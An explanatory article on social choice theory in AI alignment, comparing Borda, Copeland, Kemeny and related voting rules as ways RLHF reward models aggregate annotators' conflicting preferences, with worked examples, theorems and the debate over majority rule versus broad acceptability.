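# Voting rules for combining conflicting human preferences in AI alignment: Borda, Copeland and their rivals

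## How conflicting preferences become one training signal

Voting rules turn many people's rankings of a set of options into one collective choice or ranking. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, use these rules to analyse how language models learn from human judgements and to propose other training methods. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on people's opinions about which answers are good. Those people often disagree. Some prefer blunt answers and others gentle ones, and they may want opposite answers on abortion or immigration. Because the developers are training a single model, they have to combine these judgements into one signal at some point in training. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has dealt with problems of this kind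 since the eighteenth century.

### The three steps of RLHF

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with comparisons. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator recruited by the developers marks the better one. Some projects ask annotators to rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs. In voting theory, the annotator would be called a voter and the responses candidates.

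The developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. For every comparison in which an annotator preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, the training procedure charges a penalty of

log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

and it adjusts the network to make the sum of these penalties as small as possible. The penalty is close to zero when the preferred response has much the higher score. When the scores stand in the wrong order, it grows roughly in proportion to the gap. Once fitted, the network can also score responses that no annotator has seen, which is the reason for having it: people can judge only a tiny fraction of what a language model might write.

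Last comes policy training. The language model (the "policy", in the language of reinforcement learning) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A KL constraint holds the policy near a reference model, usually the same language model as it stood before this stage. The name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy maximises

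average score − τ × KL(policy, reference)

where τ sets how much drift costs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, give the exact solution for a policy that can take any form: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ). With τ at 0.1, a response that scores 0.5 above a rival gains on that rival by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. So a small difference in scores can become a very large difference in behaviour, and an error in the scores grows with it.

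Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. They start from the same objective, and their training data contains the same disagreements.

### Why a single reward model pools votes

A standard reward model does not receive the annotator's identity as an input, so it gives each response one score for all annotators. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses a and b, and 80 of them prefer a. Training raises the score of a relative to b for each of those 80 labels and lowers it for each of the other 20. These effects balance when the predicted chance of preferring a is 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. The 20 dissenters make the gap smaller but do not change its sign, so policy training still shifts the language model towards a for all of its users.

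This is sensible if the 20 made a mistake. RLHF rests on the assumption that there is one standard of quality, which every annotator perceives with some error. For many tasks this is roughly true. Whether a summary gets a date right, for example, is a matter of fact. Condorcet's jury theorem supports pooling judgments in such cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, if annotators judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority of them is right more often still. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and in a group of eleven, 92%.

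The theorem offers no support when the dissenters want something different rather than being mistaken. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with an invented case. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions, and asks its customers which answers they find useful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority, but poorer students lose advice they depend on to see how they could afford college.

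If 80% of the customers are well off, the comparisons in this case look just like those of a uniform population that prefers the other content and makes a mistake one time in five. The two situations are indistinguishable from the pooled labels, and collecting more labels from the same customers only gives a more precise estimate of the 80%. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the annotators' answers but is not available to the reward model. The plainest example is who the annotator is, but another is what the annotator was asked to judge. One dataset from the AI company Anthropic combines comparisons in which people judged helpfulness with others in which they judged harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the whole set is not given information about which was which.

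Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that such methods fit an "average" preference and treat human variation as noise when it is signal. Halpern and colleagues describe the consequence in terms of voting. When annotators fundamentally disagree, fitting a reward model both estimates preferences statistically and decides whose preferences prevail, without stating a rule. Each annotator's influence is also a by-product of the method. The penalties add up over comparisons rather than people, so somebody who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of somebody who labels 100.

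### Noise and disagreement in one model

Theorists write P(a over b) for the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response a to response b. In the example of the 100 annotators, P(a over b) is 0.8. Researchers can estimate these pairwise preference probabilities from comparison data, and most of the voting rules proposed for alignment require no other information.

The commonest account of how the answers come about is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a utility u, a number for how much the annotator values it, and the annotator prefers a to b with probability

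1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

If the utilities are equal, this probability is one half. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. For two responses whose utilities differ by 0.5, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better one 62% of the time, and an annotator with β = 10 more than 99% of the time. The loss used to train a reward model is derived from this formula. Minimising it finds the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable, assuming that all annotators share the same utilities. β does not need to be estimated separately because it only changes the scale of the scores.

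The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. The annotator picks a favourite, choosing each response with probability proportional to exp(β·u), then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on down the list. For example, if three responses have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and β is 2, their weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The best response comes first with probability 0.67, and the middle one then comes second with probability 0.73, so the annotator reports the true order a little less than half the time. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, describe an equivalent model in which the annotator perceives each utility with an independent random error and sorts the responses by perceived utility. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, with scale 1/β, the rankings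 are distributed exactly as in Plackett-Luce. In both versions, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that one response ranks above another.

Neither model, taken alone, has room for people who want different things. A mixture model makes that room. The population consists of groups, each with its own utilities u_g and its own share w_g of the votes, and the pairwise preference probability is the average over groups:

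P(a over b) = Σ w_g / (1 + exp(−β(u_g(a) − u_g(b))))

Noise and disagreement are now separate quantities. A higher β makes each person answer more consistently but doesn't reduce disagreement between groups. Two groups of equal size with opposite preferences give P(a over b) = 0.5 however consistently their members answer, and so does a population that is indifferent between a and b.

### Borda, Condorcet and Copeland

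The two rules at the centre of the debate both work from the pairwise probabilities. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda presented his in the 1780s. On a ballot with m candidates, the one in first place gets m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last, and the candidate with the most points wins. The points that a voter gives a candidate are the number of rivals whom the voter ranks below it. Adding up points is therefore the same as adding up wins in pairwise comparisons, and the rule can do without full rankings. Divided by the number of voters and of rivals, the total becomes an average probability, the Borda score:

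Borda(a) = (1/(m − 1)) × Σ P(a over b), summed over all other responses b

In words, this is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a to a randomly drawn alternative.

Borda's contemporary Nicolas de Condorcet defended majority voting between pairs in an essay of 1785. A Condorcet winner is a response a that beats every other response by majority, meaning that P(a over b) > 1/2 for every b other than a. There may be no such response. Suppose one annotator ranks a above b above c, a second ranks b above c above a, and a third ranks c above a above b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each annotator's ranking is coherent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so whichever response is selected, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always selects the Condorcet winner when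 there is one. Condorcet-consistent rules differ mainly in how they handle cycles.

One of the simplest is due to Arthur Copeland, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, who set it out in a seminar paper of 1951 under the title *A "Reasonable" Social Welfare Function*. The Copeland score counts victories:

Copeland(a) = the number of responses b with P(a over b) > 1/2

Copeland's rule picks the response with the most pairwise victories. Versions of the rule treat ties differently, for instance by giving each response half a point. Among m responses, a Condorcet winner has m − 1 victories, which no other response can match, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent. However, it ignores margins, so a win by 51 to 49 counts as much as a win by 100 to 0. Similar ideas predate Borda and Condorcet. Ramon Llull proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus proposed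 a variant of Borda's count in the fifteenth century.

### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Five people rank three colours, which can be thought of as three possible responses to a prompt that asks for the best colour. From best to worst, two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The table shows how many people prefer each row's colour to each column's colour, and the resulting scores.

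| | over red | over blue | over green | Borda points | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Borda's rule selects red, with 7 points to blue's 6, even though a majority of voters rank blue first. Blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner, and Copeland's rule selects it, as every Condorcet-consistent rule must.

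There is a case for red, because two of the five people put blue last and nobody puts red last. Red makes sense if the aim is an answer the whole group can live with, but someone who thinks three should outvote two has a reason to pick blue. Borda and Condorcet already disagreed about this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the question as still unsettled.

Borda's rule is harder to defend when green drops out. Two people still rank red above blue and three still rank blue above red, but blue now wins by 3 points to 2. When green was an option, red got 5 points from being ranked above it and blue got only 3, and those 2 extra points turned red's one-point deficit into a one-point lead. Borda's rule thus violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice between two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Copeland's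 rule selects blue with or without green, but it does not meet the requirement in general either. In the cycle of a, b and c above, all three tie with one victory each, but a beats b if c is removed.

In an election, the list of candidates is usually settled before anyone votes, and the voters can see it. The candidates in RLHF are responses generated by a language model, and which ones appear depends on how the developers sampled them. Dependence on irrelevant alternatives is therefore a more practical worry in RLHF than in a club election, where voters might tolerate it.

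The same five people also show why a mixture of groups does not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Everybody prefers red to green, and most people prefer blue to red. If one set of utilities produced these choices, blue would have a higher utility than red, so everybody would prefer blue to green too, but only three out of five do. No assignment of one score per colour reproduces all the proportions in the table, so any reward model must get some of them wrong. The fitting procedure determines which ones. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the standard procedure orders the colours by their Borda scores, with red on top.

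### The proposal to choose the rule openly

Halpern and colleagues cite work from 2017 onwards that applied social choice to the ethics of AI in general. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for applying social choice to the training of language models. This position paper by twelve researchers drew on a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Conitzer and colleagues argue that a single reward model trained on data from people with different views already aggregates their preferences, in a form they call "rather intransparent or flawed". On this view, developers are using a voting rule even if they haven't chosen one, and would do better to choose it deliberately and say what it is.

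The choice of voting rule can determine which candidate wins. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters and three candidates in which three well-known methods produce three different rankings from the same ballots. Borda's rule puts C first, then B, then A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, puts A first, then B, then C. Ranked pairs, which resolves a majority cycle by dropping its narrowest victory, puts B first, then C, then A.

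Conitzer and colleagues expect several benefits from a principled choice. A system that takes account of a broader group of people is likely to be fairer, and those people are more likely to accept it. It should also be more accurate on questions of fact, since a diverse group is less likely to overlook something. The argument for accuracy is that of the jury theorem, and it applies only to questions with a factual answer. Fairness and acceptance also matter in disagreements of value, but they depend on who gets to vote, which no counting rule settles. Conitzer and colleagues treat that as a separate question, along with what form feedback should take and whether more experienced annotators should count for more.

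Reinforcement learning from collective human feedback is a proposal to add a step between the comparisons and the reward model. In the simplest version of RLHF with rankings, one annotator ranks the responses to a prompt, and that ranking goes directly into the training data. Under the proposal, a jury of annotators ranks the same responses, a stated voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model trains on the result. A second version combines preferences later. A model first learns to predict how an annotator with given characteristics would rate any response. The developers then choose a sample of characteristics that matches the population the system will affect, and a stated formula combines the predicted ratings. For the admissions chatbot, a jury drawn from the company's customers would underrepresent low-income students as much as the customer base does. The second version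 could give those students their proper share, if the model predicted their ratings accurately.

By 2026 there was enough work of this kind for Halpern and colleagues to survey it. They too want developers to choose explicitly how to handle disagreement, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues for training methods that make the trade-offs between voting rules "explicit and auditable". Halpern and colleagues also point out two ways in which training differs from an election. First, annotators judge only a sparse sample of responses, so the outcome has to generalize to responses, prompts and users that the data do not cover. Second, people interact with the trained policy, not the reward model, so a collective ranking with good properties is useful only if those properties survive the rest of the process.

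Among researchers who accept that the pooling needs attention, five positions have formed:

- Keep Borda's rule, because it favours responses that are broadly acceptable.
- Use Copeland's rule or another one that respects majorities, so that a response with majority support against every rival wins.
- Choose at random between responses, with probabilities set by a maximal lottery, a random choice that no other random choice beats on average.
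- Represent groups separately, by giving each a share in the outcome or a reward model of its own.
- Accept that no voting rule is enough, partly because Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that every rule must give up some reasonable requirement.

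## The case for Borda: favour what is broadly acceptable

Standard reward modelling already follows Borda's rule, at least in theory, so developers who are content with the rule don't need to build a new algorithm. They can draw on two centuries of argument about what it does well, but they still have to show that its choices are good.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the developers have unlimited comparisons between m possible responses to one prompt, and every pair of responses comes up equally often. Suppose also that the reward model is unrestricted, meaning it can give each response any score without affecting the other scores. The theorem needs no assumption about the annotators, so the pairwise preference probabilities may come from any mixture of tastes, moods and mistakes.

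Theorem: if the scores r minimise the training penalty, then r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b).

For the proof, write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with β absorbed into the scores. With unlimited data the penalty is, up to a constant factor,

L(r) = Σ P(a over b) × log(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), summed over all ordered pairs a, b

Now differentiate with respect to r(a). Each rival b contributes two terms, one for the comparisons that a wins and one for those it loses, and together they come to σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a over b). This is the model's predicted chance that a beats b, minus the real one. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so the predictions and the real probabilities have the same sum over all rivals. Dividing both sums by m − 1 turns the second into the Borda score:

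Borda(a) = (1/(m − 1)) × Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all other responses b

It remains to show that a higher score r(a) means a higher Borda score. A comparison of a with itself counts as half a win, since σ(0) = 1/2. Including it makes the sum run over all m responses, whichever response a is, so (m − 1) × Borda(a) + 1/2 = f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)). Every term of f increases with t, so f is strictly increasing, and the two scores rank the responses in the same order.

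In the previous section's example of five people and three colours, minimising the penalty on the people's preferences gives red a score of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0.

| | Real share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner, but each colour's average is right. Red beats a random rival 70% of the time in both columns, blue 60% and green 20%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes what training does when no set of scores reproduces the data. Training then finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities with the smallest KL divergence from the real ones, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. If the developers sample some responses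 more often than others, the Borda score becomes an average weighted towards those rivals.

The theorem also requires the training loss to have a minimum. If a response wins every comparison, its score can grow without limit. A small penalty on large scores prevents this, and the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues covers training with such a penalty. The assumption of an unrestricted reward model is a more serious limitation, because a real network uses the same parameters for all responses and its scores can depart from the Borda order.

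Halpern and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, policy training multiplies a response's probability by a factor that rises with its Borda score. The Borda winner therefore gains the most proportionally, but it may not become the most common response if the reference model hardly ever wrote it.

### From tournaments to hidden context

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in the middle of the proof in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results. In a tournament, it means that the fitted strengths predict each player's actual number of wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and others restated it later. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula actually generated the results. Under that assumption, the theorem is reassuring but not very surprising, because the Borda order is the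 order of true strength.

The result matters more when the assumption fails, because the scores no longer measure anybody's utilities and we can use the theorem to work out what they do measure. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) stated the theorem in the form closest to the one above, in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF, writing an annotator's utility as u(a, z), where z is what they call the hidden context. P(a over b) is then the share of cases z in which u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z), with ties counting half.

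z can be the annotator's identity or instructions, but it can also be the day of the week or a random lapse of attention. The theorem depends only on P(a over b), so it holds for all of these, and the reward model averages over them all in the same way.

### Breadth, margins and strength of feeling

Borda's defenders see this averaging as a virtue when one model has to serve everybody. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) gives an example. Of 100 annotators, 45 prefer response x to z and z to y, while the other 55 prefer y to x and x to z. A majority ranks y first, but the other 45 annotators all rank it last. Everyone ranks x first or second, so nobody ranks it last, as with red in the example of the five people's colours. The Borda scores are 0.725 for x, 0.55 for y and 0.225 for z, so x wins.

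Copeland's rule selects y, with two victories to x's one, however narrow y's majority is. Under Borda's rule the size of the majority matters. If everyone else keeps the ranking x, z, y, then y overtakes x only once y's supporters make up more than two thirds of the total. Some developers discard the size of each majority before training by replacing the labels on each pair with the majority's verdict. Halpern and colleagues point out that this step turns Borda's rule into Copeland's.

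If the 45 annotators move z to the bottom, so that their ranking is x, y, z, then y wins by 0.775 to 0.725, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and y. The previous section presented this kind of reversal as a defect, but Maskin argues that it can be reasonable, because the position of z is evidence of how strongly people feel about the choice between x and y. Somebody who ranks z between x and y probably sees a wider gap between them than somebody who ranks them next to each other.

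The reasoning assumes only that an outsider who knows nothing about the three responses has no reason to expect any of them to be more valuable than another. The three utilities are points on a scale. If z lies in the middle, the distance from x to y is the whole range between the highest and lowest points, and otherwise it is only part of that range. For utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected values are 0.75 for the best response, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.25 for the worst. Each step down the ranking lowers expected utility by the same amount, just as each step lowers Borda's points by the same amount, so in this case the Borda winner also has the highest expected average utility.

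The assumption is less plausible for responses sampled from a language model. If an annotator ranks three paraphrases of one answer between x and y, Borda's rule counts four steps from x to y, although the paraphrases reveal little more about the strength of the annotator's preference than a single answer would.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give another interpretation of the Borda score, as an average percentile. A response's score is the percentile of its utility among all the responses for each annotator, averaged over annotators. Every annotator has a scale of the same length, so nobody can gain influence by caring enormously about one answer. In the example of the college admissions chatbot, this harms the low-income students, whose large benefit from hearing about the Pell Grant counts only as a difference in rank. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with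 the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Maskin's characterisation

Maskin's main result gives Borda's rule a justification that few rival rules have. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more candidates into a collective ranking. No such rule can work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator and also satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maskin thinks the last condition is too strict, because it forbids using evidence about how strongly voters feel. He proposes a weaker condition, under which the collective order of x and y must stay the same if every voter keeps x and y in the same order with the same number of other candidates between them.

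This weaker condition still prevents vote splitting, which is what makes independence attractive. Maskin illustrates this with the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. Trump has the most first places, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% move Rubio from the top of their ranking to the bottom, Kasich has 60% of the first places and wins. These voters do not rank Rubio between Kasich and Trump before or after the change, so under the weaker condition the change cannot reverse the order of Kasich and Trump. Counting first places therefore violates the condition, and instant runoff violates it in other cases.

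Borda's rule is the only one that meets the weaker condition together with six milder requirements:

- It produces a ranking for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all candidates alike.
- If x rises relative to y in somebody's ranking, x does not fall relative to y in the collective one, and a tie between them breaks in favour of x.
- If separate groups of voters all arrive at the same collective ranking without ties, its top candidate also comes top when the groups vote together.
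- The collective preference does not jump from x to y without passing through a tie as voters' shares change gradually.

A special case illustrates the proof. Suppose that voters hold only the three rankings of a Condorcet cycle, xyz, zxy and yzx, with the best option first. If each ranking has a third of the votes, symmetry forces a tie. Voters with the first two rankings all place x directly above y, so the weaker condition treats them as interchangeable when comparing x and y. The two options therefore still tie whenever these voters together make up two thirds of the total. If their share is larger, x must beat y, and if it is smaller, y must beat x. Borda's rule gives the same result, because each of these voters gives x one point more than y, and each of the others gives y two points more than x.

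Maskin proves the theorem for an infinite population in which each voter has negligible weight. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend it to finitely many voters by requiring that a small change in preferences not affect the outcome too strongly. The theorem depends on the full list of requirements. Gabriel Gendler found a different rule for three candidates that meets all of them except the one about separate groups, and Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, examines such alternatives.

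Most common voting rules satisfy the milder requirements, so the case for Borda depends mainly on the new condition. Anyone who accepts that positions in a ranking are evidence of how strongly people hold their preferences has a strong reason to choose Borda's rule. A majoritarian will reject that premise and say that 55 people should outvote 45 however strongly the 45 feel.

### When the majority loses and blandness wins

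That majoritarian complaint is the oldest objection to Borda's rule, and the theorem does not answer it. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* argues against the mathematician Donald Saari, whose defence of Borda it calls arguably the most vigorous and systematic ever developed.

In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan try to settle the matter by measuring what is lost under each rule when the two principles conflict. The loss under Borda's rule is the majority's lead as a share of its votes, and the loss under majority rule is the Borda winner's lead as a share of its points. For the five people and three colours, the loss is (3 − 2)/3, or 33%, under Borda's rule and (7 − 6)/7, or 14%, under majority rule. Averaging over possible sets of rankings, they conclude that the loss is smaller under majority rule.

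However, this measure can't decide between the principles, because its result depends on a convention for assigning points. With the 2, 1 and 0 points that Nitzan and Nitzan award, the loss in the example of the 100 annotators is 24% under majority rule and 18% under Borda's rule, so Borda's rule is better. Maskin awards 3, 2 and 1 points instead. That leaves every Borda ranking unchanged but cuts the loss under majority rule to 14%, which makes majority rule better.

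Blandness is a more practical worry for a chatbot. Suppose that 51 annotators rank four answers to a political question in the order A, B, D, C, and the other 49 rank them C, B, D, A. A and C take opposite sides, B is balanced and D is evasive. Borda's rule selects B with a score of 0.67, against 0.51 for A, although B is nobody's first choice. Developers may want that for a political question, but when the request is for a joke or a poem, the rule still selects an answer that everybody finds passable, and distinctive answers that some people love and others hate become rarer. Halpern and colleagues call this the classic critique of the rule.

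B's victory also depends on D. Without D, the scores are 0.51 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.49 for C, so A, the narrow majority's favourite, wins. B won because everyone ranked it above D, a weak answer that about half of them ranked above A and the rest ranked above C. Whether Borda's rule finds the compromise depends on which poor answers happen to be in the sample, and near-duplicates can also change the result.

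### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian?

Another defence of Borda's rule is that it sometimes gives people high utility on average, whether or not it treats majorities and minorities fairly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. That condition fails in the Pell Grant example, where people disagree about one type of content. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities. Ratings would provide enough information to do so, but people can exaggerate them, and Maskin notes that we have no experiment to verify how strongly a person feels.

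Because annotators' answers are noisy, a person who slightly prefers a to b will choose b fairly often, while a person with a strong preference rarely will. The proportions therefore contain some information about intensity. When β is small, the Bradley-Terry formula is nearly a straight line, and P(a over b) is close to 1/2 + (β/4) × (the difference in average utility), so the Borda order is the order of average utility. As β grows, the curve flattens at both ends, and a strong preference counts for hardly more than a mild one.

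*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examined how badly this can go wrong by studying distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and what a method delivers. For RLHF with a KL constraint, this ratio can grow exponentially with β when annotators differ. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defended the method in a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison and the reference model. If the two are the same, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

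The Borda theorem helps explain this, because a Borda score measures how well a response does against the responses in the comparison data. If those responses came from a source other than the language model, a response may score highly because it beats rivals that the model would seldom produce. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a mismatch between the two sources always causes some loss, but the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

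Oko and colleagues' defence of RLHF applies to a version that clips the reward to keep very large scores from dominating. Their bounds assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, each with their own utilities, and that average utility is the right goal. The guarantee also covers only the population average, so a minority could still get a poor result. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that disagreement alone ruins RLHF, and it gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of the reference model's own responses instead of reusing comparisons of another model's output.

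### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues did not propose to replace Borda's rule. Their remedy in 2023 was distributional preference learning, which trains the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each response in place of a single number. In one version the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the model's predicted chance that a beats b is

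Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. In both, a wide spread marks a response on which hidden context matters a great deal. More labels from the same annotators do not make it disappear.

In an artificial test, the possible responses were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for a response equalled the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The responses at the top therefore had the highest average utility, but they ranked last in half of the cases. A standard reward model followed the Borda scores and placed these responses near the middle. The distributional model gave them a wide spread, which alerts a developer to the sharp division behind the middling score.

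The main experiment used an equal mixture of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A standard reward model trained on the mixture sometimes scored a harmful answer above a safe refusal because the harmful answer was more helpful. The distributional models detected more hidden context in the mixture than in either half alone, without being given labels for which comparisons came from which half. Siththaranjan and colleagues then ranked responses by the low end of their predicted range, so that an answer had to look acceptable for both helpfulness and harmlessness. For one version of the method, this roughly halved the rate of harmful preferences but reduced accuracy in judging helpfulness by about two percentage points.

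Ranking by the bottom of the range is also a rule for settling disagreement, and it is more cautious than Borda. A small group's strong objection can push a response far down the ranking, which suits safety questions but would make the blandness problem worse. The method also treats the scores of a and b as independent draws, even though a single annotator judges both. It can therefore show that people are divided about the two responses, but not that the same people like both.

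Later work has tried to recover that missing structure. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population and their shares. One comparison is not enough, because it takes more than one answer from the same person to show which preferences go together. Developers could then optimise whatever measure of welfare they chose. Other researchers replace a single reward model that has a wide spread with several models, each representing a coherent point of view.

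## The case for Copeland and other rules that respect majorities

Developers who keep a single reward model can still change how it combines people's preferences. Majoritarians think they should hold a vote on every pair of responses and favour the responses that win these votes. Copeland's rule is the simplest way to do that, and developers can implement it by relabelling their training data.

### One vote on every pair

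The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets a single changed vote break a tie. Condorcet's idea was to apply majority voting to each pair separately when there are more options. Every annotator then has exactly one vote on whether a is better than b. Under Borda's rule, that vote counts for more if the annotator ranks other responses between a and b, which is how 45 annotators outweighed 55 in the earlier example with x, y and z. Majoritarians see no reason why a third response should give the 45 extra weight.

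The number of weak responses on the list also matters less under Copeland's rule. In the political question example, Borda's rule selected the balanced answer B only while the evasive answer D was on the list. Copeland's rule selects A, the narrow majority's favourite, with or without D. A Condorcet winner stays the Condorcet winner if other responses are removed or if new ones that lose to it are added, so a batch of poor samples in RLHF cannot change the result.

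If developers choose any response other than the Condorcet winner, most annotators would prefer the Condorcet winner, and a later side-by-side test would reveal this. Copeland's rule also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every response that b beats, so a has at least one more victory than b.

When all annotators share the same utilities and the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the choice between Borda and Copeland doesn't matter. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that in this case the response with the highest utility is the Condorcet winner, and that standard RLHF finds it.

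### Condorcet's 81 voters

An article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) discusses an election with 81 voters and three candidates that Condorcet invented to argue against Borda's rule.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. Borda's rule selects B, with 109 points to A's 101. B would also win under any other scale that gives more points for first place than for second. A and B are each last on 11 ballots, but B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 first places and 39 second places.

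Donald Saari, the mathematician who defends Borda, explains such cases away with a cancellation argument. If Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40, we can pair each of Bill's supporters with one of Sally's. Each pair is a tie, so Sally wins because of her remaining five supporters. With three candidates, Saari lets two opposite rankings cancel in the same way. He also lets the three rankings of a Condorcet cycle cancel, because each candidate is first once, second once and last once. Condorcet's election contains ten sets of ABC, BCA and CAB, and one set of ACB, CBA and BAC. Removing them leaves 20 voters who rank the candidates ABC and 28 who rank them BAC, so B wins.

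The philosopher Mathias Risse replied to Saari in *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003) and then in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*. He accepts that opposite rankings cancel, but argues that a cycle is a tie only for someone who cares about candidates' positions in the rankings. Of three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B and one prefers B to A. Removing ten sets of these three rankings from Condorcet's election takes away 20 votes for A over B but only 10 for B over A, which turns A's lead of 41 to 40 into a deficit of 21 to 30. People have reason to accept this step only if they think elections should measure each candidate's standing rather than settle disagreements about pairs.

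Risse defends Kemeny's rule rather than Copeland's. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking of all the options that agrees with the most votes, summed over every pair. In Risse's example of 48 voters, 33 prefer A to B, 27 prefer A to C and 26 prefer C to B. The ranking A, C, B therefore has the support of 86 votes, four more than any other. This ranking respects as many individual judgements as possible, so it is the best compromise in the sense of having the fewest disagreements with the voters' own rankings. An extension of Condorcet's jury theorem shows that, if there is a true ranking and voters are right about each pair more often than not, Kemeny's ranking is the most likely to be the true one.

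A version of the jury argument also supports Borda. If voters are right only slightly more than half the time, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be the best. This version might be more relevant to developers with very noisy annotators, because they need one good response more than a correct ranking.

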